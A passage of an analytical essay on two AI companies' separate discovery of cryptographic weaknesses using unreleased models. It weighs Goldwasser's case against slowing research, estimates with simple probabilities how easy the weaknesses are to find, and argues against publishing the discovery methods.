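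They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, in support of their position. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published by Fortune that week, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies added that "American labs are not the only research labs."

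This resembles the argument that a dangerous capability will exist soon anyway. That argument is often little more than a guess, but here two companies had found weaknesses separately, which was some evidence for it. Suppose five laboratories could have looked for such weaknesses, each with a 60% chance of success if the weaknesses are easy for the latest models to find and a 10% chance if they are hard. At least two laboratories would succeed 91% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should then be 92% confident that the weaknesses are easy to find. That confidence should be lower if the two companies used similar methods or picked up hints from each other.

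Even so, the weaknesses may be easy to find only for models as capable as the unreleased ones that discovered them. If other developers are also four to seven months behind in this skill, and the gap is counted from December, they would catch up between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. That would leave them little time to spare, and slower organisations may not finish before other developers catch up.

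Goldwasser's argument is a convincing reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to repair them quickly, since a pause by two American companies would not stop anyone else. It does not justify publishing the methods, which would help other laboratories catch up sooner. The joint statement may already have helped them a little. Ding's model of warnings applies here, since rivals now know that there is something to find and that AI models can find it. The companies withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which makes it harder for others to work out how capable their own models would need to be.
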